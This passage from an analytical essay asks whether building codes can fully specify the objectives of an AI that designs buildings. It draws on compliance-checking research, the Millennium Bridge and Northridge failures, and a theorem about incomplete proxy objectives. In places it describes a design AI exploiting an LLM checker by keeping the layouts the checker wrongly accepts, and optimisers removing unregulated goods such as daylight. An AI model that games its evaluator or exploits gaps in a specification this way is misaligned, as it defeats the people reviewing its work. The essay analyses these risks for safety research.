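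### Where "adequate" stops the process

One of the British healthcare guidance documents that Soliman-Junior and colleagues examined has a clause about machinery such as boilers and ventilation units, which an office also needs. It asks for "adequate space around the plant and services to permit inspection, maintenance and replacement". This is a performance-based clause, but an engineer can begin as before. The objects are the machines and the space around each of them, and the rule is

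Adequate(space around m) for every machine m.

The logic is sound, but the building model has no entry for whether a space is adequate, so the software has nothing to look up.

The engineer could replace "adequate" with a number, such as 800 mm of clear floor on every side. The software can check a prescriptive clause like this, but it would give the wrong answer for a machine whose filter slides out by 1,200 mm. The engineer could instead define "adequate" by its purpose. There must be a path along which the machine can leave the room, and a position from which a technician can reach every part that needs servicing. The software can check the path using geometry alone, but reach depends on the technician's body, so the checker now contains a human model. Finally, the engineer could leave the question to a human reviewer, but then the AI has to design the plant room without knowing what the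 reviewer will accept.

"Readily accessible" causes the same trouble. Whether a shut-off valve behind a ceiling panel is readily accessible depends on who has to reach it, how quickly, and whether they can be expected to have a ladder.

Soliman-Junior and colleagues distinguish two kinds of subjective requirement. A requirement is artificially subjective if better drafting would remove the subjectivity. For example, one document requires adequate sound insulation between rooms but doesn't cite the acceptable noise levels given in another. They also include the clause about plant space, because drafters could work out the dimensions from ergonomics. A requirement is naturally subjective if it concerns something abstract, such as a children's play area that is "safe and secure". Removing artificial subjectivity is a direct form of precompilation, since the drafters finish modelling people and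 write down the answer. Natural subjectivity is harder to deal with in this way. The line between the two is also uncertain. They class "flexible enough", used of a waiting area, as artificially subjective, but admit that it might still be naturally subjective after redrafting.

People can still find measurable substitutes for abstract aims. Gautam, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Towards an automated AI-based framework for floor plan compliance checks*, describe the earlier Australian High Life study, whose researchers turned policies on daylight, ventilation, privacy and other aspects of apartments into 122 measures. Research assistants with architectural training then applied the measures by hand to the plans of 10,553 dwellings. For example, they inferred natural cross-ventilation from the layout and the positions of windows and balconies. Software could in principle do the same, but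 the measure is only a stand-in for fresh air. A flat beside a busy road could score well even if its residents never open the windows.

### Open texture, ambiguity and conflict

"Adequate" is vague because it has no clear boundary, and any careful drafter can see this. Words that look precise can have a different problem, called open texture, where nobody may notice any doubt about the word until a new case arrives. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart gave the standard example, a rule that forbids vehicles in a park. The rule plainly covers a car, but it is unclear whether it covers a bicycle, roller skates or a toy car. The drafters could settle these cases with a list, but a list written in the 1950s would not mention delivery robots. Hart argued that general words have a core of settled cases with doubtful ones around it, and that no drafter can foresee all the doubtful ones.

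A written building code can leave it unclear whether a word such as "room" covers a new kind of object. Many offices now contain freestanding soundproof booths for phone calls. Suppose that a clause written before these booths became common requires a smoke detector in every room. A booth has walls, a door and a person inside, but it is also furniture that the tenant can sell. Someone has to enter it in the building model as either a space or furniture before any check can run, which makes the question easy to miss. If they choose furniture, the software will report that every room has a detector, even if the booth has none. The formula looks exact only because someone has already decided the doubtful case, perhaps without thinking about fire.

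Ambiguity is a different fault. An ambiguous sentence has two or more readings, each of which may be perfectly precise. Take the invented clause "Corridors and stairs serving more than 50 people must have emergency lighting". It could mean either

(corridor or stair) and more than 50 people ⇒ lighting,

or

corridor or (stair and more than 50 people) ⇒ lighting.

On the second reading, even a corridor that serves three people needs lighting. The drafter can leave this ambiguous in English, but the translator has to choose one reading to write a formula. The purpose of the clause usually makes one reading more sensible, but choosing it requires someone who knows that purpose.

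Cross-references add more work for the translator than uncertainty about what a rule means. Soliman-Junior and colleagues counted 385 references to 158 other publications in the five healthcare documents. A translator has to follow each reference and repeat the work when the other publication changes.

Clauses can also conflict. For example, a fire clause may require a heavy door that closes by itself, while an access clause limits the force needed to open it. If no door on the market satisfies both, the AI's optimisation problem has no solution. Defeasible logic lets the translator make the problem solvable by ranking one clause above the other, but the translator is then choosing whether to weaken fire protection or wheelchair access, and neither clause specifies which. A human designer would probably ask the code official to accept an alternative, such as a powered door.

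### How much of a code can become rules

In one of the more careful counts, Soliman-Junior and colleagues divided five British documents on healthcare buildings into about 3,800 separate requirements, and three researchers with the same training classified each one. They judged 49.7% to be subjective and found that 53% could not be turned into logical rules, leaving 1,801 that could.

They then sorted these using the scheme in Solihin and Eastman (2015), *Classification of rules for automated BIM rule checking development*, which groups rules by how much data and computation a check needs.

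| Class | What the check needs | Example from the healthcare documents | Requirements |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A small amount of data already in the model | A clean utility room should be 8 or 12 m² | 1,695 |
| 2 | Simple values calculated from that data | A play area should have 2 m² per child, with the number of children based on the number of waiting places | 82 |
| 3 | An extended data structure | A staff rest room should allow for 40% of staff at once | 24 |
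| 4 | A "proof of solution" | None found | 0 |

Nearly all the requirements that could become rules were therefore easy ones, with 94% in class 1. It is more worrying for precompilation that none were in class 4. A demand for safe escape would seem to belong there, because a designer has to meet it by showing that a particular solution works. Apparently, none of the clauses in these documents that would need such a demonstration became rules.

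Existing software could handle even less. One of the documents contained 782 requirements. Of these, 419 could become logical rules, but Solibri could check only 221, or 28% of the total. The rest didn't fit the types of rule built into the program. *Capabilities of rule representations for automated compliance checking in healthcare buildings* (Zhang, Nisbet and colleagues, 2023) likewise found that existing methods of representing rules had limited capabilities.

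These shares may not apply to offices. Much of the healthcare material is good-practice guidance, and a legally binding office code may contain more numbers. But nearly half the requirements came from a single document full of room dimensions, and the subjective share would have been higher without it. The count also gives every clause equal weight, whether it concerns fire or a cupboard.

Some of the "translatable" requirements also lose part of their meaning. One is that designers should consider automatic lighting in toilets. Software can check only whether the lights are there, so it would fail a designer who considered them and decided against them, even though the clause allows that decision.

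The results are much better for chapters that consist mostly of quantities. Shi and colleagues cite Zhang and El-Gohary's SNACC system, which extracted rules from the IBC's 2009 chapter on concrete and applied them to a building model. It found 98.7% of the violations, and 87.6% of those it reported were real. The strength of a concrete wall is therefore much easier to put into rules than the comfort of a waiting room, and it is also the part of the office for which the AI least needs a model of people.

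### When several people encode the same law

If translation involves so many choices, two competent translators may produce different rules. Researchers have tested this with legislation as part of the "rules as code" movement, in which "code" means software. Witt, Huggins and colleagues (2023), in *Encoding legislation*, asked three legally trained research assistants to turn sections of Australia's Copyright Act into defeasible logic. Each had up to 7.5 hours a week for two weeks and could not talk to the others while encoding.

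In the first week, the coders encoded four exceptions to copyright, such as the one for research or study. Before the second week, they met online for two hours and agreed on a list of key terms. They then worked alone on three other sections covering what copyright protects and what infringes it. The researchers measured similarity by dividing the number of terms or rules that two coders shared by the average number in their two files. They did this for the files as submitted and again after standardising spelling, tense and format.

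| Average similarity between two people | Week 1 | Week 2, with agreed terms |
|---|---|---|
| Terms, as submitted | 4.3% | 57.6% |
| Terms, after tidying | 39.6% | 84.9% |
| Rules, as submitted | 0% | 1.0% |
| Rules, after tidying | 16.9% | 38.7% |

Agreeing on a vocabulary seems to have helped a good deal with the terms but less with the rules. Even in the second week, after tidying, two people had well under half of their rules in common.

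The low figures overstate how much the three disagreed about the law. The comparison was textual, so "A or B implies C" counted as different from the pair of rules "A implies C" and "B implies C", which together have the same effect. One person also split the Act into much finer pieces than another, and used 106 terms in the first week where a colleague used 47.

Some differences did concern the law. One participant treated "research or study" as a single term, although an Australian court had considered research and study separately. The Act also lists matters that a decision-maker "shall" have regard to, and one of the three participants encoded them without the obligation. The same mistake in a building code would make a required handrail optional.

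The experiment was small, and the participants had already worked together. The sections differed between the weeks, so some of the improvement may have come from easier text, and Witt and colleagues say they cannot compare the two weeks directly. The result is best read as a warning against treating one translator's version as the only possible one.

They also propose a longer procedure, which they call legal alignment, that follows the way Australian courts read statutes. The translator reads the words, then their context in the Act, then the purpose of the Act, and turns to general principles of interpretation if the meaning is still unclear. After writing the rules, the translator tests them on cases with known outcomes. This resolves many doubts, but some depend on facts that nobody has yet, such as whether a future news report will contain "sufficient acknowledgment" of a work. The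 participants marked such terms with an asterisk to show that a person would have to decide.

A format such as IFC already gives translators of building codes shared names for doors, stairs and spaces. But translators can still agree on a wrong rule, and a later mathematical proof would not reveal the mistake, because it can validly show that an office satisfies a wrongly translated clause. Errors in rules also spread further than an error by one official. Witt and colleagues recall Australia's "robodebt" scheme, whose software contained legal errors. The government wrongly raised hundreds of thousands of welfare debts, and a class action ended in a settlement worth more than A$1.8 billion.

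Researchers on rules as code have since become more doubtful about literal translation. Burdon, Huggins and colleagues (2024), in *From Rules as Code to Mindset Strategies and Aligned Interpretive Approaches*, report a move towards strategies that treat encoding as interpretation. Cristani, Governatori and colleagues (2025), in *Explainability by design*, argue that the mapping from text to rules implicitly contains an explanation of the text. Having that explanation in writing would help a reviewer of the office AI's rules, because the finished formula doesn't show which readings the translator rejected.

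### Language models as translators

Large language models (LLMs), which learn from human writing, could do much of this work faster. In *Large Language Model-Driven Code Compliance Checking in Building Information Modeling*, Madireddy, Kim and colleagues (2025) had GPT, Claude, Gemini and Llama models write checks as Python scripts, which ran inside the design program Revit. They tested the system, which they call semi-automated, on a house and an office building. They report that it saved time and improved accuracy in finding faults such as rooms of the wrong size. Commercial programs already do related work, and Madireddy and colleagues mention one whose compliance reports some city permitting departments accept.

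LLMs made many mistakes in early attempts to write the rules. Shi and colleagues review work by Fuchs and colleagues in which GPT-3.5 translated building regulations into a formal language and scored about 70% on a measure that penalises both missing and invented elements. In a separate study, Fuchs and colleagues trained T5 and BART on examples of such translations, and some of the rules they produced left out part of the logic or referred to objects that did not exist. Shi and colleagues add that ordinary training on examples can encourage a model to make things up, because it teaches the model to answer even when it doesn't know.

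Their own system is meant to reduce such errors. They took 732 passages from Singapore's codes, including its fire code, for which experts had already written working Python checks. They reduced each check to an outline giving the names of its parts, their inputs and how they fit together. They then trained Mistral 7B, a fairly small model, on 664 pairs of passages and outlines. In a second stage, the model produced several outlines for each passage and was rewarded more for those closer to the experts' version. Compared with the first stage alone, this reduced the differences from the experts' outlines by up to 21.3% on a measure of structure and 41.0% on a measure of wording. The resulting model also did better than leading general-purpose models that had seen only a few examples.

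The test set had only 68 passages, and some shared text or outlines with the training set. More importantly, an outline can resemble the expert's and still lead to the wrong verdict on a building. Shi and colleagues intend the outlines as a starting point for experts, who still have to fill in the details.

LLMs can also apply a code directly, without first producing a fixed set of rules. Xiao and colleagues built a system that takes a question about a building, finds the relevant fire clauses and links them to the parts of the building model they concern. On 679 questions with answers verified by experts, it was right 84.3% of the time. They report an 8.6% improvement over a single LLM with similar tools. If errors were independent, it would answer ten questions about the office without a mistake only about 18% of the time. This accuracy may be good enough to help an engineer who reviews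 each answer, but it is too low for the system to serve as the constraint in an optimisation problem.

Wan and colleagues compared two ways of using an LLM to apply an energy standard. In the first, the LLM retrieved passages from the standard and reasoned about them. In the second, more conservative method, it extracted data about the building and passed them to COMcheck, a US Department of Energy program that contains rules people have already written. When asked for the lighting allowance of a 500 m² bank, the second system identified the inputs COMcheck needed, converted the units and returned 3,019 watts. The researchers found this method more rigorous and more flexible, although their evidence consists mainly of demonstrations. Its success is weaker evidence that LLMs can translate codes into rules than it might seem, because people had already done that translation for COMcheck.

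These systems are difficult to compare because each team uses its own questions and its own measure of success. Shared test material is starting to appear, such as *CODE-ACCORD* (2024), a collection of building regulations for generating rules, and *Towards a Benchmark for Fire Safety Code Interpretation in the Hong Kong AEC Industry* (2026). The published error rates may also be out of date, because GPT-3.5 and Mistral 7B are old or small by the standards of late 2026. Newer models will probably invent fewer objects and miss fewer cross-references. But when a clause doesn't contain a number, even a better model will have to supply one from what it knows about people.

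### Where the human model goes

An LLM that reads the clause about plant space and decides that 600 mm beside a boiler is too little may be drawing on maintenance manuals, accident reports and complaints from technicians who scraped their knuckles. This is a model of people, and a useful one. Solihin and Eastman (2016), in *A Knowledge Representation Approach in BIM Rule Requirement Analysis*, observe that rules are often much more complex than their wording suggests, because interpreting them completely requires the knowledge of human experts. Nay (2023), in *Law Informs Code*, argues more broadly that legislators can't write an if-then rule for every future case, so they also use standards such as reasonable care, which people can apply to new situations because they share an understanding of what is expected. Nay wants AI systems to learn this understanding.

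In precompilation, a translator without a model of people can therefore handle only the clauses that a committee has already fully specified. Translating "adequate" well requires predicting what people need or would accept. The office AI may still contain no human model, but only because the translator has one. An LLM translator clearly violates Kumar and Garrabrant's condition that no system that models humans should write the specification.

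Their condition may be stricter than a narrow design tool needs. If the LLM writes all the rules before the design begins, and people review them, it can't adjust the rules to suit a particular design. The office AI receives a list of formulas and can't query the LLM. The model of people also stays in the component that needs less engineering ability, and the powerful optimiser doesn't have one. That separation is still useful to someone worried about a highly capable system that understands its judges.

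The review is the weak point. Kumar and Garrabrant feared that a system which models people would produce work that looks good to its auditors, and here such a system writes the rules that the auditors read. This matters little for the stair clause, because an engineer can compare the formula with the sentence. But "adequate" gives no number to compare, so the reviewer may accept 700 mm because the LLM's explanation sounds sensible. Tests on existing buildings would help if some of those buildings have plant rooms that are slightly too cramped. Such rooms are needed because nobody complains about a rule that is too lenient until a technician can't reach the boiler, whereas people usually notice a rule that is too strict because it rejects good buildings and takes floor space from the developer.

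The separation is much less useful if the office AI can consult the LLM throughout the design. The office AI could then try thousands of layouts and keep those that the LLM wrongly accepts, and it would learn more about people from each answer. The separation disappears if the same LLM both interprets the code and draws the building.

A cautious developer could use the LLM only for clauses that already contain their numbers, and have people translate the rest. Only 35% of the requirements in the healthcare documents were quantitative, so if an office code were similar, people would have to translate about two thirds of its requirements. Much of that work would be needed only once for each edition of the code, and every developer could share the cost. But adequate space around one boiler may not be adequate around another, so a person would have to interpret some clauses again for each building.

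## What a design can get wrong while meeting every clause

Even if the translators make no mistakes and the office AI satisfies every clause, the building can still go wrong because of a missing judgement. This is a consideration that matters to people but that the code does not settle for that particular design. For example, the code may have no clause about whether staff can hold a private conversation at their desks.

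Missing judgements in buildings are hard to count because a researcher would have to list everything that went wrong for the occupants and compare the list with the code clause by clause. Researchers have done this for websites, whose accessibility rules are much like a building code.

### How many real problems do guidelines cover?

The World Wide Web Consortium, which sets web standards, publishes the Web Content Accessibility Guidelines (WCAG). These are testable criteria, such as a text alternative for every image, at three levels of strictness (A, AA and AAA). For *Guidelines are Only Half of the Story* (2012), Power, Freire and colleagues asked 32 blind people to carry out ordinary tasks, such as booking concert tickets, on 16 websites. Ten people tried each site, thinking aloud and rating the severity of each problem they met. The researchers collected 1,383 instances of problems and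 checked whether a WCAG 2.0 criterion clearly addressed each one, and whether the page met that criterion.

| What the guidelines did about the problem | Share of instances |
|---|---|
| No criterion clearly addressed it | 49.6% |
| A criterion addressed it, but the page did not meet the criterion | 42.0% |
| The page met the criterion, and the user had the problem anyway | 8.4% |

The guidelines therefore covered 50.4% of the problems, but full compliance would at best have removed those in the middle row and left the other 58%, or about 800 instances. Even that estimate is optimistic, because nobody knows whether meeting those criteria would have solved the problems.

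The largest group of problems not covered by the criteria, with 187 instances, involved information that was missing from the page where users expected it or appeared somewhere unexpected. On a museum's site, for example, users followed a link to an exhibit and found nothing about which room it was in. Users also complained 117 times that they couldn't tell where a link led, and in 41 of these cases the page had properly met the criterion on describing links.

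Power and colleagues argue that accessibility guidelines should address problems such as a confusing layout, which some people would call a usability problem and leave out. One reason is that earlier research found that blind users rated the problems they shared with sighted users as more severe than sighted users did. The label hardly matters for the office, since the tenants need a building that works for them either way.

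One site met WCAG 2.0 at its strictest level and still produced 51 problems, six of them in the most severe category. This evidence is limited because Power and colleagues audited only home pages, and the site's other pages may have broken some criteria. Sites that violated more criteria tended to cause more problems, so the guidelines seem to be of some use. The 50.4% may also understate their value, because it leaves out problems that sites prevented by following a criterion. That effect is probably modest here, since most of these sites complied badly, but in a fully compliant building nearly all the remaining problems would be ones the code had missed, however good the code was.

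*Validating WCAG versions 1.0 and 2.0 through usability testing with disabled users* (Rømen and Svanæs, 2012) tested two websites with seven disabled people and a control group of six. WCAG 1.0 could have identified 27% of the accessibility problems, and WCAG 2.0 about 32%. Allowing for the small sample raised these figures to only 42% and 49%. *TaskAudit* (2025) cites a study in which the newer WCAG 2.1 covered 22 of 36 types of problem, or 61%. That doesn't establish an improvement, because one common type that the guidelines miss could cause more trouble than ten rare types they cover.

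Automated checks find fewer problems than checking against all the guidelines would. Mateus, Silva and colleagues (2021), in *A Systematic Mapping of Accessibility Problems Encountered on Websites and Mobile Apps*, combined 38 studies and found that automated tools covered less than 40% of the types of problem on websites and less than 20% on mobile apps. Expert inspectors found more, though not everything that users found. The office AI has the same limitation as the automated tools because it can use only rules that a machine can check.

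Better checks could close some of the gap. *A11yLTLNav* (2026) argues that automated evaluation should consider whether people can find their way around a site as it changes, as well as whether each element meets its technical requirement. An equivalent check on the office would follow a wheelchair user's whole journey from the street to a desk, instead of measuring each door separately.

These percentages don't carry over to building codes, and some code clauses, like the stair factor, are rarely tested in practice. The studies are more informative about everyday use. They show that experts can write careful, testable criteria for a particular group of people and still miss about half of the problems those people have.

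### Satisfaction in certified offices

There is evidence from real offices, though it concerns a voluntary rating scheme. The American LEED (Leadership in Energy and Environmental Design) programme certifies buildings as green if they earn enough points for features such as low energy use, clean air and daylight. In *Occupant satisfaction in LEED and non-LEED certified buildings*, Altomonte and Schiavon (2013) analysed 21,477 survey responses from 144 office buildings, 65 of them LEED-certified. The certified and uncertified buildings were similar in age and size. Occupants rated their satisfaction from −3 (very dissatisfied) to +3 (very satisfied).

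| Average satisfaction with | LEED offices | Other offices |
|---|---|---|
| The building overall | 1.08 | 1.07 |
| Air quality | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| Amount of light | 0.92 | 1.33 |
| Temperature | −0.11 | −0.10 |
| Sound privacy | −0.96 | −0.88 |

Certification made almost no difference to overall satisfaction. The largest differences, in air quality and light, were about 0.4 points in opposite directions, and the researchers classed every effect as negligible.

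A building can be LEED-certified without earning the credits for comfort, so equal average satisfaction in certified and uncertified offices might only mean that many certified offices had skipped those credits. Altomonte, Schiavon and colleagues (2017), in *Indoor environmental quality and occupant satisfaction in green-certified buildings*, checked this by using 11,243 responses from 93 LEED offices to compare buildings that had earned a given indoor credit with buildings that had not. They found that earning the credit did not substantively raise satisfaction with the feature it was meant to improve, and they suggest that some of the reasons are outside the designers' control.

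Other research is more favourable to certification. Altomonte and Schiavon describe a study by Newsham and colleagues that paired 12 green buildings with 12 similar conventional ones and found higher environmental satisfaction in the green buildings. Its sample was much smaller, at 2,545 responses, but it included physical measurements, which the larger survey lacked. The larger survey also didn't select its buildings at random, and most of its LEED offices had qualified under early versions of the scheme.

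The comparison doesn't test whether building codes make offices better, because both groups presumably had to comply with one. Occupants in both groups liked their buildings on the whole but were dissatisfied with sound privacy, by nearly a full point. The LEED versions in these studies had no credit for acoustics. Altomonte and Schiavon note that credits for daylight and views may encourage low partitions and hard surfaces, which let conversations carry. So a rule about one concern can worsen another that has no rule, and a strong optimiser would have more ways of doing this than an architect.

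### A phenomenon missing from the code

London's Millennium Bridge, a slender steel footbridge over the Thames, opened on 10 June 2000 and closed two days later because it swayed. On opening day the deck moved sideways by up to about 7 cm, and people stopped or held on to the handrails. The bridge was strong enough to carry them but very unpleasant to walk on.

People take about two steps a second, and each step pushes down and slightly to one side. Because the left and right feet alternate, the sideways push repeats about once a second, close to some of the bridge's natural frequencies. British bridge rules at the time covered vertical vibration from walkers but not sideways sway from a crowd. Such sway seemed a minor concern because the pushes of N people stepping independently largely cancel. The total grows only with √N, so 400 people push about 20 times as hard as one.

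That reasoning fails once the deck moves. People on a swaying surface adjust their steps to keep their balance, and the adjusted steps push the deck further in the direction in which it is already going. Engineers at Arup, who had designed the structure, estimated this extra force at k × v per person, where v is the sideways speed of the deck and k is about 300 newtons per metre per second. A simplified model treats the deck as a mass m on a spring of stiffness s, with damping c:

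m x″ + (c − kN) x′ + s x = 0.

Here x is the sideways displacement, x′ its speed and x″ its acceleration. Damping takes energy out of the sway and each walker puts some in. If N is below c/k, the sway dies away; above c/k, it grows until people stop walking. A fuller model, which accounts for the deck moving less near the ends of a span, has the same kind of threshold. When Arup tested one span with a growing crowd, the sway stayed small until about 160 people were walking on it, then increased rapidly.

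The usual explanation is that walkers fell into step with the bridge's sway, which made the sway larger and drew in more walkers. Igor Belykh, John Macdonald and colleagues argued in 2021 that the instability can start before anyone falls into step. Walkers who move their feet sideways to keep their balance can add energy to the sway on average, even if each keeps to their own rhythm. Walking in step may therefore be a consequence of the sway.

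Arup fitted dampers, which raised the damping c and therefore the threshold, and the bridge reopened in 2002. British rules now let designers assume that a footbridge is safe from this instability if it has no significant sideways frequency below 1.5 Hz. Otherwise they have to show that it has enough damping for the expected crowd. The frequency limit is a successful example of precompilation, but it was introduced only after the bridge was built.

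A model of people would not necessarily have prevented the mistake. The designers were people who knew how walking feels, and Japanese engineers had already described similar sway on a crowded footbridge in 1993. A general understanding of what people want from a bridge would have helped little, because the designers were missing a detail of how bodies keep their balance.

The Millennium Bridge also complicates an example in *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?*, a post by an AI safety researcher who used to work at an engineering firm. In the post's example, engineers know exactly what they want from a bridge: it must not fall down, or sway more than a stated amount under stated traffic and wind. The requirement for the Millennium Bridge was clear enough, but the engineers were wrong about the traffic, because the force from the crowd depended on the sway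 it caused.

### A false belief written into the code

Many American office buildings resist earthquakes with steel frames whose beams and columns meet in rigid welded joints. Engineers expected the beams to absorb energy in a strong earthquake by bending permanently without breaking. The 1988 edition of the Uniform Building Code, then in use in California, included a standard joint with welds at the top and bottom of the beam and bolts in the middle.

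On 17 January 1994 an earthquake of magnitude 6.7 struck Northridge, in Los Angeles. Inspectors later found brittle cracks in the welded joints of more than a hundred buildings, including some where the beams had hardly bent. None of these buildings collapsed. Fireproofing and cladding hid the cracks, so in some buildings people discovered the damage only by chance.

Here the code's clause covered the right subject but was wrong. It was based on laboratory tests from around 1970, on joints smaller than many that engineers later used. To save money, engineers had since moved to fewer and heavier frames, with thicker steel and larger welds. A common weld metal cracked easily, and a steel strip left in place after welding created a notch where cracks could start. Some of the welding was also poor, which inspectors should have caught.

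The strength of the steel caused a less obvious problem. Codes specify a minimum, and mills often supplied steel well above it, which can make a joint less safe. Suppose a weld cracks when the stress in the beam beside it reaches 320 megapascals (an invented figure). A beam that yields at the specified 250 bends first and protects the weld. If the mill delivers steel that yields at 340, the weld cracks before the beam bends.

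Within the year, an emergency change to the code removed the standard joint and required test evidence. For the most demanding type of frame, American steel rules now require that a joint survive repeated sideways movement of up to 4% of the storey height, or 160 mm in a storey 4 m high. One approved joint uses a beam narrowed a short distance from the column, so that the beam bends there rather than at the weld.

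This failure had little to do with people, so an AI with no model of people would have been at no disadvantage. It might have done better than the engineers if it had a good model of how thick welds crack. But an AI told to minimise cost subject to the 1988 clause would have had no reason to use that model to check whether the clause was right.

### A technology without tested clauses

Suppose the developer wants the eight-storey office built from cross-laminated timber, which is made of boards glued in crosswise layers to form panels thick enough for walls and floors. Before the 2021 edition, the IBC's ordinary rules limited timber offices to six storeys, even with sprinklers. A taller one needed individual approval, and the AI would have had no complete set of clauses to satisfy.

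Extending the old clauses to cover two more storeys would have been risky. A standard fire rating measures how long a wall or floor lasts in a furnace that follows a fixed temperature curve. This works well enough for concrete, but a timber wall is also fuel. Because the furnace follows the same curve whatever is inside it, the rating doesn't include the heat the wall would add to a fire in a real room.

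The glue also affected how much wood a panel lost in a fire, and nobody could have calculated that effect from clauses written for solid beams. Thick timber burns slowly because the charred surface protects the wood beneath. At a typical rate of 0.65 mm a minute, a panel loses 78 mm in two hours. But in some fire tests the glue softened and charred layers fell off, which exposed fresh wood and let the fire flare up again. A common assumption in European design is that fresh wood then chars at twice the normal rate until 25 mm of new char protects it. On that assumption, a panel with 35 mm layers loses about 103 mm in two hours.

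The solution took several years. In 2017, a committee of the International Code Council arranged full-scale fire tests in a furnished two-storey building. The North American standard for cross-laminated timber panels tightened its requirements for glue in 2018. The 2021 International Building Code then allowed timber offices of up to 18 storeys if noncombustible material covers all the timber.

### Do principles, margins and tests carry over?

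Drafters learn from existing buildings, so codes are most complete for the kinds of design that people have built many times, such as an eight-storey concrete office. A developer hardly needs an advanced AI to design one of those. People who want powerful AI confined to engineering mostly hope for things that nobody has built, such as the nanotechnology that Hubinger mentions, and the coverage claim is weakest for those designs.

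*Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?* makes a stronger version of this argument. An AGI that founds and runs a company would work on tasks that nobody can yet describe, just as nobody in 1994 could have written a specification for a modern cloud computing business. A commenter replies that robust methods could still make narrower tasks reliable. The author answers that a car proven on a dry indoor track may fail at high speed in cold rain. An engineering AI is somewhere in between, since its operators know what a bridge or an office is for but may not know which conditions matter for a new type of structure.

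An engineer could object that good practice never relied on having a clause for everything. Engineers apply general principles to new materials, add safety margins to allow for what they don't know, and test components before they trust the whole system. The same post offers some support. Its author's former colleagues built a component for the Parker Solar Probe, a spacecraft that flies through the sun's outer atmosphere. The component worked the first time, although they could not test it there beforehand.

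General principles are the easiest part of a code to apply to new designs. A performance-based clause requiring that a footbridge not sway uncomfortably would have applied to the Millennium Bridge unchanged. But, as with the demand for safe escape, someone would still have had to predict people's behaviour, including how a crowd walks on a moving deck. Principles are easy to apply because they leave out details, but some of the details in a code come from earlier modelling of people.

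Safety margins help only if the designer knows which quantity to increase and in which direction. At Northridge, stronger beams made some joints worse. A cautious designer of the Millennium Bridge might have doubled the number of walkers in the calculation. If the walkers stepped independently, that would have raised the predicted sideways push by only about 41%, and the calculation would still have contained no threshold. Doubling the damping would have helped a great deal, but nobody had a reason to do it.

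Staged testing worked well for timber, where engineers could burn a test building and inspect the glue. It is less reliable when a system has a threshold. If a bridge's threshold is 160 people, a test with 80 would produce little sway and the bridge would pass. Similarly, in the post's example, engineers who fear that a nuclear weapon might ignite the atmosphere learn little from first exploding a much smaller one.

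However, it also recommends tests that produce measurements to compare with a theory, instead of just a pass or a fail. For the bridge, the simplified equation gives a remaining damping of c − kN, so half the critical crowd would already have removed half the damping. Engineers who measured how quickly the sway died away could have anticipated the limit, if they had thought to take the measurements with people walking on the deck.

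The space probe was an easier case in one respect, because the sun's atmosphere doesn't react to a sensor the way people react to a structure. Walkers adjust their steps to a bridge, and office workers change how they use a building. Testing these reactions requires people, sometimes in large numbers, and some tests would be unethical. A fire drill shows how fast calm employees walk downstairs, but nobody will fill an occupied office with smoke to see how they behave in a real fire. The objection is therefore much stronger for a new beam than for a new evacuation method.

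A developer could at least make the gaps visible by attaching a range of validity to each clause. American steel rules already do something like this by listing the beam sizes for which tests support an approved joint. The AI would use the clause inside that range and refer the design to an engineer outside it. This might have caught the oversized joints before Northridge, because beam size is an obvious thing to record. It would not have flagged the Millennium Bridge design unless the drafters had recorded sideways frequency, which had not seemed important. It would also send most unfamiliar designs back to human engineers, even though those designs were the main reason for wanting an advanced AI.

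## What happens when a strong optimiser designs against a fixed code

The engineers behind the Millennium Bridge and the Northridge frames ran into gaps in their codes without looking for them. A strong optimiser probably will too, because it compares so many designs. Suppose that one in 10,000 of the office designs that pass the code passes only because of a gap in it, and that these designs are cheaper than all the others because they leave out something people need. An architect who draws ten passing designs and keeps the cheapest has about a 0.1% chance of choosing one of them, while an AI that does the same with 100,000 has a chance of more than 99.99%.

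Architects also have habits that make up for gaps in the code. They give offices windows and reuse a large beam size where a smaller one would do, even when no clause requires it. These habits may be part of the reason a code has led to good buildings for decades, and an optimiser doesn't have them.

### A theorem about incomplete objectives

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models an optimiser whose instructions leave out some of what people care about. In the model, the state of the world has L attributes, s₁ to s_L, and people's utility, U(s), rises with each of them. Resources are limited, so only states with C(s) ≤ 0 are possible, where C also rises with every attribute. Each attribute i has a floor bᵢ, below which it can't fall. The AI receives a proxy objective that depends on only J of the attributes, where J < L. It then changes the world step by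 step until the proxy is as high as it can go.

If this process settles at a final state, every attribute that the proxy omits ends up at its minimum. Suppose the proxy omits daylight, and some daylight above the minimum remains. The AI could then raise its score by removing a little daylight and using the freed resources to improve an attribute in the proxy, so the state was not final.

This need not be a disaster, because the floor may be tolerable. The main theorem gives the conditions for a disaster. Take the set of possible states in which people have a utility of at least u:

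{s : C(s) ≤ 0 and U(s) ≥ u}.

The condition is that this set is compact (here, closed and bounded) for every u. Roughly, pushing the world far enough in any direction gives a result that is either impossible or bad. The theorem then says that for any level of utility, any proxy that omits something, and any omitted attribute whose floor is low enough, fully optimising the proxy will push utility down to that level or below. The condition is also necessary, because without it the result fails for some proxies.

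Diminishing returns are the usual reason for the condition to hold. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define the sensitivity of an attribute as

(∂U/∂sᵢ) / (∂C/∂sᵢ),

which is the utility people gain for each unit of resources spent on it. The condition holds if sensitivity never rises as an attribute grows and eventually falls towards zero, provided that U and C are sums of separate terms for each attribute and that more of an attribute always costs at least some minimum amount. Resources moved into the proxy's attributes then do less and less good, while the losses elsewhere do not shrink.

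The theorem holds however the AI searches, but it describes only where optimisation ends. In one of the paper's examples, a content recommender optimises a proxy that includes advertising revenue and engagement quality but omits content diversity and community well-being. Total utility rises at first, levels off and then falls, so a developer who judged the system by its early results would approve of it.

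The model also assumes that lowering an omitted attribute always frees some resources, which isn't always true of buildings. If the façade has to be glass for some other reason, daylight takes no extra resources, so the optimiser gains nothing by removing it.

### The same problem with constraints

A building code consists mostly of constraints, so the theorem doesn't apply to it directly. Suppose the office has a budget of 100 units, of which structural strength needs 40 and safe escape needs 30. No clause covers daylight, but human architects spend 20 on it by habit and leave 10 unspent. An AI that minimises cost spends 40 on strength, 30 on escape and nothing on daylight, leaving 30 unspent without breaking any rule.

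In the model, savings are the only attribute in the AI's proxy. The clauses set minimums of 40 for strength and 30 for escape, while daylight has a minimum of zero. The constraints have no effect once the design meets them, so a strength of 45 scores no better than a strength of 40. The cost objective therefore reduces all three attributes to their minimums, which removes the daylight.

Suppose d units of daylight are worth 10√d to people, so that the first few units matter most, and each unit of savings is worth 1. Apart from strength and escape, which are the same in both designs, the architects' office is worth 10√20 + 10, or about 54.7, and the AI's office is worth 30.

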